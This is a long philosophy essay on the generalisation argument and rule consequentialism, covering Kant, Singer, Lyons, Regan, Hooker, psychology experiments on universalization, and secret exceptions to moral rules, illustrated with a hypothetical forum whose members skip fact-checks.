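Kant's example is someone who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise they do not intend to keep. If everybody by nature made false promises whenever it benefited them, everybody would know this, and nobody would believe a promise. But the borrower's plan works only if the lender believes one. The borrower would have to imagine a world that both has and lacks the practice of promising, so the maxim fails at the third step. Kant thought the duty to avoid such maxims allows no exceptions for convenience.

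In Kant's example, the plan to get a loan by making a false promise fails the universal law test because it works only if other people do not all act on it. Kant is not predicting that everyone will do this, and his argument does not require one false promise to encourage others. The maxim would fail in the same way if the lender died the next day and nobody ever heard of the loan. This step of the argument also does not depend on how unpleasant a world without promises would be.

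A policy of never helping anyone passes the third step, since we can conceive of a world where nobody helps. Kant thought it fails the fourth because people necessarily want to be happy and cannot expect to be happy without ever needing help, so they cannot rationally will such a world. The resulting duty is looser and requires people to help others sometimes and to some extent.

On the forum, the result of Kant's test depends on the purpose in the maxim. A member who posts from memory in order to be believed without checking relies on readers' trust, which they would have less reason to give if everyone did the same. This resembles the false promise, though the contradiction is weaker because memory is often right. A member who only wants to save ten minutes would still save them if everyone posted from memory, so that maxim passes the third step. It probably fails the fourth, because anyone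 who uses other people's figures needs some of those people to check. But the fourth step only supports a duty to check sometimes and to some extent, which a member who skips one check in ten already meets. Kant's test therefore counts more clearly against deceiving people than against occasional carelessness.

### Singer's argument from bad results

Singer's generalisation argument doesn't need a contradiction. It needs only a bad result, and his examples in 1955 included refusing to vote and refusing to serve in a war. In his 1961 book, *Generalization in Ethics*, he derived the argument from two premises:

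- If it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, then not everyone ought to do it.
- If not everyone ought to do something, then no one ought to do it without an adequate justification.

"Not everyone ought to be careless" can mean that the members ought not all to be careless together, or that some particular member ought not to be careless. Critics can accept each premise on one of these readings without accepting the conclusion. It is plausible that the forum's 100 members ought not all to be careless together. The premise about justification is also plausible, because it is close to Hare's universalisability, but it applies only if some particular person ought not to be careless. That does not follow from the claim about all 100 together. Similarly, a lifeboat may be unable to hold all the passengers on a ship even though it could hold any one of them.

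In 1963, David Keyt used three counterexamples to argue that Singer's argument either is invalid or has a false premise. Lucey (2015), in *The Generalization Argument Defended*, replies that in each counterexample Keyt ignores one of the restrictions Singer placed on the argument.

The restrictions are meant to handle acts that aren't wrong even though it would be bad if everyone did them. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food. If everyone dined at six, nobody would be driving ambulances then. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* cites Hooker's example of a canoe that would sink if everybody sat in it at once.

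Singer says the argument about doctors fails because it is "invertible", meaning that it would also be disastrous if nobody did the act. Without any doctors, many people would die. He rejects the argument about dinner because it is "reiterable", meaning that it would work just as well against dining at seven or any other hour, and so would prove that nobody should ever dine. The same goes for any particular canoe at any particular moment.

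Singer also allowed "everyone" to mean everyone in certain circumstances, and he allowed exceptions that not everybody could claim. A member whose child has just gone into hospital may post without checking, because few members will have such a reason at the same time. Everybody could claim that checking is tedious, so that is no excuse. As long as few members are careless, everybody could also claim that one more lapse will do no harm, so that is no excuse either.

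The restrictions that exempt doctors and diners do not exempt carelessness. A forum with no careless members does very well, and the argument does not depend on an arbitrary hour or place. The restriction on invertible arguments also has a rationale beyond removing awkward cases. If it would be disastrous for everyone to do something and disastrous for nobody to do it, the question shows only that some people should do it and others should not, without showing which people should.

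*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), a psychology study, suggests that people who ask "What if everyone did that?" really mean "What if everyone felt free to do that?" Everybody already feels free to become a dentist, and society survives because most people don't want to. This reading explains more than Singer's restrictions do, because it also covers when a risky act is acceptable. Suppose a lake can withstand seven people using a powerful new fishing hook. If only three people want to use it, all three may, but if ten want to, none may.

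The drawback is that what a person is allowed to do then depends on other people's tastes. If only 15 forum members find checking tedious, all 15 are allowed to skip it, but if 30 do, none of them are. And if everyone wanted to be a dentist, this version of the question would make it wrong for anyone to become one. Invertibility handles that case better.

A 1970 article, *The true function of the generalization argument*, offers a simpler explanation. It argues that people ask "What if everyone did that?" only about breaches of existing rules, to show how undesirable it would be not to have the rule. Nobody asks it about becoming a doctor, because no rule forbids that. On this account, the existing rule makes the act wrong, and the question only reminds people why the rule is worth having. So someone who wanted to introduce a norm of giving sources on a forum that lacked one could not use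 the question to argue for it.

### Which description of the act?

To ask what would happen if everyone did the same, we have to decide what counts as the same act. Levine and colleagues give the example of John, who uses the new hook on 17 July. The rule to imagine might be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. People who choose the description themselves can make almost any act look harmless by adding details that fit few other people.

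The obvious remedy is to include only relevant details, but philosophers have found relevance hard to define. David Lyons proposed in 1965 that, roughly, a detail is relevant if it affects the results. Gruzalski (1981), in *Utilitarian Generalization, Competing Descriptions, and the Behavior of Others*, argues that both this criterion and an earlier one by Jonathan Harrison let in details that everybody agrees are irrelevant, such as a voter having missed lunch.

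Lyons's criterion excludes being called John, but it includes how many other people are doing the same thing, which matters much more.

### Lyons's result

In the threshold version of the forum, a lapse is harmless unless exactly 20 other members are careless. The number of other careless members therefore affects the results of a lapse, so on Lyons's criterion it belongs in the description of the act. "Being careless" then divides into three kinds of act, depending on whether fewer than 20, exactly 20 or more than 20 others are careless.

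| Other careless members | Effect of one more lapse | Act consequentialist verdict | If everyone lapses who can do so in this situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 19 | Saves 10 minutes | Right | At most 20 lapse, and the forum survives |
| Exactly 20 | Saves 10 minutes, costs 100,000 | Wrong | 21 lapse, and the forum collapses |
| 21 or more | Saves 10 minutes | Right | Up to 100 lapse, and the forum collapses |

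At most 20 people at a time can be careless while no more than 19 others are, because a twenty-first would leave each of them with 20 careless others. If everyone who can do this does it, nobody suffers and the group saves up to 200 minutes. Asking "What if everyone did that?" about this act therefore gives the same answer as asking about the single lapse. The answers also match when exactly 20 others are careless. Lyons concluded that the generalisation test and act consequentialism always agree once acts are fully described.

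Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, put the reasoning in terms of rules. If breaking the rule "Do not walk on the grass" would do more good when few others have walked there, a better rule would include that exception. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism in the book, went further than Lyons. He thought that the only adequate rule would be "maximize probable benefit", which is act utilitarianism, because no list of exceptions could cover every unforeseen case.

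Critics had complained that act utilitarians must break a solemn promise, or punish an innocent person, whenever this would do even slightly more good, as Feldman (1997) explains in *On the extensional equivalence of simple and general utilitarianism*. Some utilitarians hoped to avoid such conclusions by asking what would happen if people generally did acts of that kind. If Lyons was right, this question leads back to the same conclusions.

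### Do the two tests always agree?

The table's last row shows the weakness in Lyons's argument. Suppose 50 members were careless and the forum collapsed. No single lapse made a difference, because the other 49 would still have caused the collapse. But if all 50 members had checked, the forum would have survived. The tests agree here only if the collapse is not a result of the 50 lapses, which is hard to believe, since nothing else caused it.

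Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) traces the mistake to Lyons's assumption that the results of a class of acts equal the sum of the results of the individual acts. With 21 careless members, any one of them could have prevented the collapse by being careful, so adding up the effects of their lapses gives a loss of 2.1 million minutes, although the group lost only 100,000. With 50 careless members, adding up the effects gives no loss.

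Regan also thinks that Lyons's idea of the results of fully described acts makes no sense. To find the results of an act, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose 20 members are careless, so each lapses while 19 others do. If Ann had checked instead, Ben would have lapsed while 18 others did, instead of 19. So we can't imagine removing all 20 acts together while keeping their descriptions fixed.

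According to Regan, one version of the test does agree with act utilitarianism, but only because its "what if" is no longer hypothetical. If a full description of Ann's situation includes what everyone else is doing, the people in the same situation are exactly those who do what she does. Supposing that they all lapsed is then just supposing that people did what they are already doing.

In his main example, Whiff and Poof each have a button. If both push, they produce 10 units of good, if neither does, they produce 6, and if only one does, they produce nothing. Suppose that neither is pushing. Either would make things worse by pushing alone, so both act rightly by act utilitarian standards, yet they miss the best outcome. Someone who asks "What if we both pushed?" sees that they could do better. But if Whiff pushes for that reason and Poof doesn't, they produce nothing.

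Lyons himself later used a similar case in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*. Alice and Barbara sing together. The music is good if Barbara sings high and Alice low, but best if they swap parts. If they start with the first arrangement, neither can improve the music by changing alone. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help here either, because the best result requires them to do different things.

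Brody (1967), in *The equivalence of act and rule utilitarianism*, also denied that the two theories agree, even if we take account of what other people are doing. Gertrude Ezorsky proposed, as Gruzalski describes it, that we may not add a detail to the description of an act if it would be self-contradictory for everyone to act in a way that fits it. All 100 members can be careless, but they cannot all be careless while at most 19 others are, so her proposal excludes that description and the original disaster returns. Gruzalski points out that it does not exclude missing lunch, since everybody could miss lunch.

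The deeper disagreement is over whether the description of an act should include what other people do. Lyons and the American philosopher Richard Brandt thought it should. Singer, Ezorsky and Henry Sidgwick thought that other people's conduct matters only sometimes, and there are good reasons for this middle position. We have to mention that others drive on the right to explain why it is wrong to drive on the left in France, since nothing bad would happen if everyone drove on the left. But if "the others will check" excuses one member of the forum from checking, it excuses every member, and then nobody checks.

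So Lyons's equivalence proof fails, but defenders of the generalisation argument still face a dilemma. If they include all the facts about what others are doing, asking "What if everyone did that?" adds nothing to act consequentialism. If they leave some out, they need a reason for asking people to ignore important facts. Rule consequentialists look for that reason by judging codes of rules instead of acts, while Greene and Levinstein look for it by treating the decisions of people who reason alike as linked.

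### When nobody knows what the others will do

Members of a real forum usually can't tell whether 5 or 20 others are careless. Smart recognised that Lyons's treatment does not cover cases like this, in which what each person ought to do depends on what the others do, and each has to choose without knowing that. His solution, taken from game theory, is for each person to leave the choice to chance, using whatever probability would be best if everyone used it.

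In the threshold version, the group does best when exactly 20 members lapse. If each member skipped the check with a probability of 20 per cent, however, the number of lapses would vary, and it would be more than 20 about 44 per cent of the time. On average, the group would save 200 minutes and lose about 44,000. A probability of about 8 per cent is close to the best. The forum then collapses about once in 27,000 times, and the group ends up 76 minutes better off on average than if everybody had checked.

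"What if everyone did that?" is therefore an argument against being careless as a habit, but not against lapsing occasionally at random. Choosing at random is also a fair way to decide who may lapse, since every member has the same small chance. But the gain is only 46 seconds per member, and it depends on knowing the threshold. If the forum collapsed after ten lapses instead of 20, the same policy would destroy it about 18 per cent of the time. Always checking is more sensible for people who are unsure of the threshold.

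Gruzalski makes the related argument that if we judge acts by their foreseeable results, what others happen to be doing is not a good excuse for escaping a shared burden. This is most convincing when the others' conduct is hard to predict, and less so for someone who knows that only five members are careless.

### Do people reason this way?

Levine and colleagues tested whether people ask this question when they make moral judgments. In one study, 130 people read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations were convincing. For threshold cases, such as taking more fish than a lake can sustain, 77 per cent of responses accepted the explanation "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", while only 20 per cent accepted that the act had harmed someone.

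But 52 per cent also accepted the "everyone" explanation for acts such as hitting a person, where the harm to the victim is enough to make the act wrong. Many people may agree with the phrase whenever they disapprove of something, so their judgments about cases are better evidence than the explanations they accept.

In the main experiments, participants read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish, but if more than seven people use it, the fish will die out. Some participants read that none of the other 19 wanted the hook. Others read that all 19 wanted it but had decided against it to protect the lake. In both versions, John knew that nobody else would use the hook and that no rule forbade it. Of about 600 participants, 76 per cent thought John could use the hook when the others did not want it, compared with 44 per cent when they did.

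Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that the community disapproved of the hook. So in another experiment, with 250 participants, the others did not know that the hook could endanger the lake, and all avoided it out of commitment to traditional fishing. Of the participants, 51 per cent thought John could use it. When any number of people could safely use the hook, 93 per cent thought he could, although the others avoided it just as firmly. This is good evidence against the view that people apply the question only to breaches of existing rules.

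Another experiment separated Kant's idea from Singer's. John now ran a tour boat and could raise his profits with a new motor oil, which would kill the fish if too many boats used it. He didn't need the fish, so his plan would still work if everyone copied it, and most participants agreed that it would. Even so, 71 per cent thought it was acceptable for him to use the oil when the fishermen did not want it, but only 42 per cent when they did. Like Singer, the participants seem to have cared about what would happen to everybody rather than whether John's plan would defeat itself.

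Not everyone reasoned like this. When 350 people judged using the hook for six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always approved and 18 per cent always disapproved. The other 27 per cent changed their answer with the number, mostly around the point where there would be enough interested people to damage the lake. Levine and colleagues predicted this group's answers well from how much better or worse things would go if everyone interested used the hook than if nobody did.

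The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that such reasoning usually required philosophical training. Levine and colleagues looked for it in children aged four to eleven, who heard about a boy wanting to take a stone from a path that other children used. Of the 180 who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer whether or not the other children wanted stones too. Among the rest, 26 were more approving when nobody else wanted a stone, and 11 were less approving. The researchers found the same tendency when they compared only the children's first answers. The effect is small, and Levine and colleagues advise caution about it.

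These findings can't show that the generalisation argument is valid, because people may share a mistaken way of reasoning. Someone who thinks that a harmless act can't be wrong will say that 56 per cent of participants misjudged John in the case where the others wanted the hook. Philosophers sometimes suspect that people who ask "What if everyone did that?" are really worried that others will copy the act. The experiments do count against this explanation of the participants' disapproval, because John's neighbours were not going to copy him and the researchers excluded participants who did not accept this.

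That meant excluding 394 of the 1,000 people in the first experiment with the hook and half of the 700 who judged six different numbers. Those who remained may still have found it hard to believe that a neighbour could be certain what 19 others would do. Such certainty is rare outside the laboratory, and a person who asks what would happen if everyone did the same will often be guarding against a real danger. A habit that works well in ordinary life could then carry over to cases where the danger has been ruled out by stipulation. Levine and colleagues suggest that asking the question is a quick way for one person to reach the rule that a group might agree on after bargaining. If so, asking it makes sense when there is no time to consult the group, but that does not explain why John should obey a rule that nobody has agreed on.

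Some participants may also have objected that John would be treating his neighbours unfairly. In a separate group who read that the neighbours wanted the hook but held back, 86 per cent accepted the "everyone" explanation of why John would be wrong to use it, and 56 per cent accepted that it would be unfair. The unfairness objection does not depend on imagining that everyone uses the hook, because John would be taking advantage of 19 people whose restraint keeps fish in the lake for him.

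## Should acts be judged by the code that would be best for everyone?

People who ask "What if everyone did that?" need a reason to set aside what others are actually doing. Rule consequentialists' reason is that consequences should be used to choose between whole codes of rules, not between individual acts. On their view, an act is wrong if the best code forbids it, even when the act harms nobody.

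The idea dates back at least to 1712, when George Berkeley wrote that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." Most act consequentialists think that people usually do more good by following familiar rules than by calculating. But they also think that an act which breaks the rules and does more good is still right, while rule consequentialists think it is wrong.

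### Hooker's principle

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker proposed judging acts by the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks that code. By value he means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. He uses expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability, because nobody can know which code would turn out best.

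Smith explains in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that people who have internalised a code tend to follow it, approve of others who do, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who break it. They believe these reactions are justified. They may still break the code through error or temptation. Hooker considers internalisation because it has effects that obedience alone does not. For example, people feel safer if they know their neighbours would be ashamed to steal.

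Teaching a code takes time and effort, and Hooker subtracts this from the code's value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, he compares a simple code that would produce 100 units of good once people accepted it with a more demanding one that would produce 105. If teaching the simple code uses up 1 unit and teaching the demanding one uses up 7, the simple code is better, by 99 to 98. Hooker thinks that teaching children to care about everyone equally would take far too much time and effort, so the best code requires only limited sacrifices for strangers.

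He imagines teaching each new generation because children do not yet have a moral code to give up. Otherwise the difficulty of changing sexists' minds would count against a code that treated women as equals, and the best code for Mississippi in the 1960s might have differed from the best code for Michigan. Critics ask who the teachers would be. If they already accept the best code, somebody must have taught them, and if they don't, their old beliefs will make the code harder to teach.

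When two codes are equally good, Hooker prefers the one closer to conventional morality because he thinks social changes often have unexpected bad effects.

### Honesty, civility and what people feel free to do

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that trust would suffer if everyone decided case by case. People underestimate the harm they do to others when they themselves stand to gain. If everyone knew this, and knew that others would lie whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, they would believe little of what they heard and spend a great deal protecting themselves. The best code therefore contains rules against lying and breaking promises.

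In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker notes that many people think trust would be too weak even in a society of conscientious act consequentialists. Peter Singer and David Lewis argued in 1972 that trust would not break down in such a society. Even if they are right about people who calculate impartially, Hooker's argument still applies to people who favour themselves.

A rule against lying does not cover a forum member who posts a wrong figure in good faith. A rule requiring people to check their figures needs its own justification, because each extra rule takes effort to teach. It would probably be worth that effort on the forum, where a collapse means 100,000 lost minutes, but perhaps not in conversation between friends.

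Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, expect the best code to include rules against injuring people, stealing and breaking promises. They also expect it to require people to give special weight to family and friends, and to do good for others up to a significant level of sacrifice. To discourage free-riding, the code imposes no "requirement of kindness or self-denying restraint" towards people who refuse to show the same in return. On this view, members of a forum owe courtesy to anyone willing to return it, but not to a persistent bully.

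It is less clear whether honesty counts as self-denying restraint. If it does, two members who each believe the other has lied may both start lying. The qualification therefore needs to distinguish honesty from friendliness, as Schubert and colleagues did in discussing how to treat people who behave badly.

For cases like the canoe, Hooker asks what would happen if people felt free to do something, rather than if they all did it. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* objects that the answer can change within a generation. Permission to hunt may do no harm in a thinly populated area, but leave no animals once more people move there or take up hunting. A code that changes only when a new generation learns it may adapt too slowly. A rule that mentions the number of hunters adapts faster but is harder to teach.

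### How many people accept the code?

Early rule consequentialists imagined that everybody complied with the code. Nobody would then steal or lie, so rules about punishing thieves and liars would take effort to teach and bring no benefit. The best code would leave them out, and people in the real world would have no guidance on how to treat offenders. To avoid this, Hooker assumes that only 90 per cent of people accept the code.

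The forum example shows that the assumed rate can change which code is best. Under one code, members always check. Under the other, each member skips the check at random 8 per cent of the time, which was close to the best policy for the threshold version if everybody followed it. Suppose that people who accept a code follow it perfectly, that the rest never check, and that the two codes are equally hard to teach. The table gives the group's average loss in minutes, counting the time spent on checks and the expected loss if more than 20 careless members destroy the forum.

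| Members who accept the code | Cost if they always check | Cost if they skip 8 per cent of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 924 |
| 95 | 950 | 1,224 |
| 90 | 900 | About 11,250 |

If all 100 members accept the group's code, a code that lets them occasionally skip a check works better than one that requires every check. If only 90 accept it, the other ten already use up half of the forum's margin of safety, and occasional skipping destroys the forum about one time in ten. The stricter code becomes the better one when acceptance falls from 97 to 96 per cent.

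In this example it doesn't matter whether we assume that 90 or 85 per cent of members accept the code. But suppose ten careless members were enough to destroy the forum. If 90 per cent accepted the code, the forum would collapse even if all of them checked, so checking would be a waste of time and the best code would not require it. If 91 per cent accepted it, checking would save the forum and the best code would require it. Yet it seems implausible that a member's duty depends on whether a philosopher assumes 90 or 91 per cent.

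The philosopher Michael Ridge made this objection in 2006. Hooker defends 90 per cent as a compromise, close enough to 100 for the code to be one for a whole society but low enough that people who reject it remain a serious problem. This defence supports a range rather than a single number, and Hooker admitted in the afterword to his book that he was worried about what counts as an overwhelming majority. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the choice of number is not a serious fault if the rules it selects are plausible. The example with ten careless members suggests that those rules may not always be plausible.

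### Other ways to choose the rate

Ridge would calculate a code's value at every rate of acceptance and choose the code with the highest average. Hooker and Fletcher object that an unusual value at a single rate can decide which code is chosen. In their example, one code is worth 100 whether 100, 50 or 1 per cent of people accept it. Another is worth 323 if everybody accepts it and −10 at the two lower rates. The second has the higher average, 101, although it does harm unless nearly everyone accepts it. Ridge could leave out rates that no society could reach, but an unusual value at one attainable rate might still distort the average.

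Ridge also argued that a code chosen for 90 per cent acceptance would give bad advice at other rates. If 90 per cent of people already accept good rules, someone who campaigns to convert the rest may seem arrogant, but if only 60 per cent do, campaigning may be a duty. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the general rule about doing good for others already requires campaigning where it would help enough. They think Ridge's approach would lead to separate rules for different rates, including a rule that people should make enormous sacrifices for the needy when hardly anyone else helps.

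Smith suggests comparing codes at the acceptance rate where each does the most good. Parents and teachers can influence how many people accept a code, and persuading the last few may not be worth it. In one of Smith's graphs, one code does more good than its rival when each is accepted by everyone. But the rival does more good at about 75 per cent acceptance than the first code does at any rate, so a sensible generation would teach the rival and aim for 75 per cent.

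This has a strange result on the forum, where the group does best when exactly 20 members are careless. So people who teach the rule "always check" should leave 20 members unconvinced if they can. Under the code, those members' lapses would still be wrong, even though the teachers had planned on them.

Dale Miller avoids choosing an acceptance rate by proposing, in *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism*, that a society has adopted a code when it generally teaches it, however many people accept it. The best code is then the one that would do the most good to teach. This still requires estimating how many pupils would accept a code, but that estimate is a prediction that could be right or wrong, whereas Hooker's 90 per cent is a stipulation.

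Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, object that each repair to the theory takes it further from the question that made it attractive. When Molly wonders what would happen if all of Stephen's supporters stayed at home, she isn't thinking about what to teach the next generation. This is a fair criticism of the theory as an account of what people mean by the question, but it does not show that the theory is wrong about what Molly ought to do.

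Smith raises two further problems for any version that assumes a rate, including Smith's own. One concerns rules that depend on what others do, such as "Skip the check unless exactly 20 others are careless." Everybody obeys this rule if 20 members skip and 80 check, but also if all 100 skip and the forum collapses. So there is no single answer to what would happen if everyone accepted it. The rule "always check" avoids this problem, but it requires members to keep checking even when too many others are careless for checking to help.

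The other problem is that a code's effects depend on what people who reject it do instead. Someone who rejects a rule about repaying debts might repay half, repay double or murder the lender. Smith constructs a case in which one code is better if those who reject it act selfishly, and a different code is better if they follow the prevailing morality. The forum table assumes that members who reject the code merely fail to check. If they lied, the figures would be worse. Rule consequentialists can reply that they use expected value, which weights each kind of behaviour by its probability, but this makes it even harder to tell which code is best.

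### When the best code does harm

The code that would be best if most people accepted it may do harm in a world where they don't. This is often called the ideal-world objection. In an example of Hooker's, ten people fall from a ship, and ten others on deck can easily throw them lifejackets. If each of them threw one, all ten would live, so a code that asked each person to throw one would be enough. But if the other nine on deck do nothing, someone who throws one lifejacket and stops has followed that code and let nine people drown.

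Hooker and the earlier rule consequentialist Richard Brandt answer that the best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking other rules. This rule would require the person on deck to keep throwing. Hooker's version does not demand unlimited sacrifice, but it would still apply here because throwing more lifejackets is easy.

The rule does not turn the theory into act consequentialism, because it applies only when a great deal is at stake. An act consequentialist would have people lie whenever lying did slightly more good. But the rule is vague, since a loss that counts as a disaster when it would justify a lie might not count as one when it would justify killing. It also does nothing for people who could safely make things a little better. Suppose everyone in a fishing village uses small nets, because large ones would empty the sea if everyone used them.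 One fisher could use a large net without harming the stock and give the extra income to the village. The code forbids this, and the rule does not permit an exception because nobody is facing a disaster.

People's judgments do not clearly count against the theory here. In the study by Levine and colleagues, John was in a similar position, and most participants thought he should not use the new hook while his neighbours held back. Most people also do not think the act with the best results is always right. If a parent has promised to take two children to the park, most people would think it wrong to take a neighbour's three children instead to produce slightly more happiness.

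Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, finds a different fault in the disaster rule. Woodard thinks rule consequentialism makes most sense as the view that people can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern. On this view, a forum member has a reason to check because everyone checking is a good pattern, even if that one check changes nothing. People also have reasons that come from the effects of single acts, such as saving someone from drowning. When the two kinds of reason conflict, the disaster rule decides between them solely by how much harm following the other rules would cause.

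But other things seem to matter too, including who would suffer the harm. Suppose Ann can save Ben from severe pain only by lying, and the pain is just bad enough to count as a disaster. She ought to lie. If the pain would be Ann's own and slightly worse, the rule would again require her to lie, but most people think she may tell the truth and bear the pain. Woodard concludes that people who believe in such patterns need a less tidy theory.

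The argument applies only to versions that judge rules by what happens when people comply with them. It doesn't apply to Hooker's version, which judges rules by what happens when people accept them. But Woodard points out that Hooker then needs some other explanation of why the benefits of general acceptance give one person a reason to act.

### Collapse and incoherence

For decades most philosophers thought that rule consequentialism faced a dilemma. Either it required the same acts as act consequentialism, or it contradicted itself.

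The first objection is that the theory collapses into act consequentialism. If a lie would do more good in some situation, a code that allows lying in such situations seems better than one that always forbids it. With enough exceptions, the code would require exactly what act consequentialism requires, as Lyons thought the generalisation test did. Hooker replies that this overlooks the effects of accepting and teaching a code. People could not rely on one another if they knew everybody was ready to make endless exceptions, and children could not learn them all. A short code with few exceptions therefore does more good, although it sometimes forbids the act with the best results. This reply seems right for a code that a whole society has to learn, but it is less convincing for a small group of experts who could manage a longer list.

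The charge of incoherence is that it makes no sense for a code meant to do as much good as possible to forbid an act that would do more good than obeying it. Hooker replies that neither the theory nor its followers need have this purpose. People may want above all to act in ways they could defend impartially, and believe that following the best code is one way to do so. His main argument for the theory is that it matches and ties together our moral convictions better than its rivals do. Someone who accepts the theory because they believe only consequences matter cannot answer the charge of incoherence this way so easily.

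Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, restates the objection so that it also applies to Hooker. Ranking codes by how much good they would do suggests that more good is better, and so that people have more moral reason to do whatever produces more good. When breaking a rule would do more good, they therefore seem to have most moral reason to break it. Similarly, Smart thought that the success of a class of actions is no better a reason for doing one of them than a man's having brothers in the Australian cricket team is a reason to pick him.

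Rule consequentialists could answer that a good code gives people a reason to follow it and that this needs no further explanation. Rajczi accepts that this answer is consistent, but it doesn't help a person who asks why they should follow a rule whose benefits depend on other people who may not be following it. Rule consequentialists could instead explain the reason by what everyone could rationally agree to, but then consequences would no longer be the foundation of the theory. Rajczi regards the difficulty as a drawback to weigh against those of rival theories, not as a refutation. The difficulty is close to the charge of rule worship, which concerns what a person should do when they see that breaking a rule would help.

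### A hybrid of the two theories

A recent hybrid theory keeps the act consequentialist idea that the right act is the one with the best outcome. In judging outcomes, it counts everything that is impartially good, such as well-being, but also counts having acted from a virtue as good from the point of view of the person acting. A virtue here is a character trait that would do the most good if people generally had it, and that is also desirable in the world as it is, both for the person who has it and for others. The best code still matters because it determines which traits could be virtues.

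This theory explains why people should sometimes follow the best code and sometimes depart from it. Keeping a promise to one's children shows trustworthiness, which can outweigh the slightly greater happiness that breaking it would bring to the neighbour's three children. A surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person for the organs should refuse, because respect for each person is a virtue. But on the ship, the person on deck should throw the other lifejackets, because nine lives are worth far more than the virtue of doing only one's share. The theory also avoids the puzzle about reasons, because when people should follow the code, doing so makes the outcome better from their own point of view.

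The hybrid theory doesn't specify how much acting from a virtue is worth. If it is worth very little, people should almost always do what act consequentialism requires, and if it is worth a lot, they should almost always follow the best code. One defence is that Hooker doesn't say exactly how much priority the worst off should have either, and that our judgments about cases can settle both questions. But philosophers disagree about the case of a member who could safely skip a check on a healthy forum. Under the hybrid theory, that member ought to check only if having been careful is worth more than the ten minutes the check takes.

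## Why keep to a norm when breaking it would do more good?

An act consequentialist would say that a member who could safely skip a check on a healthy forum should skip it if doing so really does more good, counting all its effects. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, gave the best-known defence of this view. He imagined a rule that produces the best results 99 per cent of the time, and agreed that people should rely on it when they are in a hurry or cannot trust themselves to be impartial. But if someone has worked out the consequences, has complete faith in the calculation, and sees that breaking the rule this time would prevent avoidable misery, Smart thought that keeping it would be "superstitious rule-worship".

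The objection is hard to answer because Smart had already counted the indirect effects. If a lie weakens people's trust in one another, or makes the liar more likely to lie again, those harms count against it. Someone who replies that breaking the rule must do hidden damage is denying that the case is a genuine exception, and so hasn't explained why a person should keep the rule in a genuine exception. The objection resembles the charge of incoherence against Hooker, but it applies to anyone who keeps a rule for its benefits, whatever their theory.

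Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of tables that saves sailors from doing long astronomical calculations at sea. Smart changed the example by imagining that the tables were right only 99 per cent of the time, while the long calculation always gave the correct position. He argued that a navigator who had done the calculation would be foolish to follow the tables when the two disagreed. But he conceded that navigators who were likely enough to make mistakes in the calculation might do better to trust the tables, even knowing that the tables were sometimes wrong. The best reply to Smart develops this concession.

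### Exceptions that work only in secret

Smart's example was a promise to a friend dying on a desert island, who wants his fortune to go to a jockey club. After being rescued, the survivor thinks a hospital would do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart thought the survivor ought to give the money to the hospital, although he was fairly sure that he himself would keep the promise out of habit. He added that if a note about the promise washed ashore in a bottle, other people would be right to condemn the survivor, because condemning people who break promises generally does good.

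Sidgwick had already explained in *The Methods of Ethics* why some exceptions to a rule depend on secrecy. Other exceptions are open to everybody. If it is right for one voter to lie when asked how they voted in a secret ballot, it is right for every voter, and if people stopped trusting such answers, that would only help to keep the ballot secret. The harder case is a person who breaks a rule while hoping that others will keep it. Sidgwick did not think this was always a mistake. He observed that an army marching over a bridge might break it down, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to do so.

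He compared lying with celibacy. It would be disastrous if everybody were celibate, but a few people may be, because most people's wish to marry is strong and does not weaken when they learn that celibacy is permissible. But people refrain from lying partly because they think it is wrong, and their reluctance would fade if everyone agreed that a person may lie whenever enough others are honest. Someone who lies on the grounds that enough others are honest needs them to go on condemning lies, and so cannot defend the lie openly.

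Secrecy removes most of the argument from influence. If nobody learns of a lapse, r is zero, leaving only the direct harm, the effect on the habits of the person who lapses, and the risk of exposure. That risk is easy to underrate. If a secret breach gains 10 units of good but would do 1,000 units of harm if it came out, a 1 per cent chance of exposure cancels the gain.

Smart considered how breaking a norm affects a person's habits, using the example of a gardener who secretly and illegally waters flowers during a drought and gives them anonymously to a home for old ladies. The water makes no noticeable difference to the supply. But the gardener will find it harder to urge other people to obey the law, and Smart thought the strain of this might do as much harm as the flowers did good. He also thought that if most people in a society reasoned as the gardener did, nobody should water their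 flowers, since what was rational for one would be rational for the others.

Sidgwick believed that a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that a secret exception would do no harm. Yet he accepted that an act might be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and concluded that people who believe this should keep that belief fairly secret. Bernard Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, who might live by one set of principles and teach their subjects another. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick because consequentialism seems to imply that people should sometimes do in secret what they should not do openly.

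A milder version of the idea is less troubling. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Peter Singer says that if asking people to make great sacrifices for the poor would lead to worse results than asking for less, we ought to ask for less. This doesn't have to involve lying, though it does mean not giving one's full view of what people should do.

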